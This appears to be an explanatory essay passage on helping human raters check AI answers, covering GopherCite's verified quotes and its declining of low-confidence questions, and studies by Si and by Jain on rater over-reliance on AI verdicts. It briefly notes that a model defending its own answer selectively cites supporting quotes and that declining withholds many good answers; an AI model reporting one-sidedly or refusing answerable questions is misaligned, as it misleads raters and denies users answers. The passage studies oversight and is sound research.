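*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind from DeepMind. The model answered each question with a quote from a source, in a format that let software confirm the quote was word for word. Human raters judged whether the quote supported the answer, and DeepMind trained a reward model on their choices. GopherCite could then generate several answers and give the one the reward model scored highest, or decline if that score was too low.

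Raters judged the model's answers to be plausible and well supported 80% of the time on a set of factual questions, and 67% of the time on questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest scores, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

These figures imply that about 60% of the withheld answers to the factual questions would have met the raters' standard, as would about 41% of those to the forum questions. If meeting that standard counts as being right, declining these factual questions was sensible only when a wrong answer lost more than about 1.5 points, and declining the forum questions only when it lost more than about 0.7. GopherCite's scores clearly helped it choose what to decline, but a user who could tolerate some errors would have lost many good answers.

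A well-supported answer can still be wrong. The source may be mistaken, or the quote may leave out a qualification in the next sentence. In the rash case, a genuine quote saying that ringworm causes a spreading red ring supports the diagnosis, and a rater who checks only that quote will approve it. A page about Lyme disease would change the verdict, but a model defending its own answer has no reason to cite it. An opponent in a debate does have a reason, so debate and citation work better together than separately.

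Citations also give less support to a decline than to an answer. To justify declining, a model can quote two sources that disagree or a page stating that historians don't know the year of an event. But it has nothing to quote if its searches found nothing. A rater can judge whether the searches were reasonable, though even a thorough search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model couldn't have answered from memory.

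### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

Raters who get help from an AI tend to accept its conclusion along with its evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers checked claims using either a model's explanations or passages from a search engine. Workers relied too heavily on explanations that were wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that explanations may not reliably replace reading the passages, especially when mistakes have serious consequences. People are less prone to this over-reliance when the model explains both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, but this can also make them distrust the AI when it is right.

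Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, looked for a better way to present AI help to raters. They used 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's responses, each already labelled accurate or inaccurate by careful raters. An AI fact-checker with a search engine got 87.7% right. Ordinary raters working alone got 75.1%, or 80.6% by majority vote.

The fact-checker was less reliable when its repeated attempts disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

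Jain and colleagues then tried ten kinds of AI assistance on these difficult sentences. Showing people the AI's verdict, confidence and reasoning made them follow the AI too often. Showing only search results and relevant extracts helped when the AI was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. With that help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that people judged about 85% of the difficult sentences correctly.

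As raters gained experience, the extracts stopped helping, and assistance that steered raters toward a verdict made them less accurate. A developer would therefore need to keep testing the assistance on questions with known answers.

Evidence doesn't always prevent misplaced trust. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people became more confident in long GPT-4 answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. They had read the answers before searching, so they may have looked mainly for support. Having raters search before they see the answer might help. It might also counter the drop in "I don't know" responses that Marcoccia and colleagues found when people had access to AI advice.

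Jain and colleagues' raters could choose "can't confidently assess", but they were asked to avoid it, and those answers were counted as errors. They could also label a sentence "unsupported", which was counted as "inaccurate". This scoring makes sense for measuring accuracy when every sentence has a known label. But a developer judging whether a model should have declined needs to distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims it leaves open.
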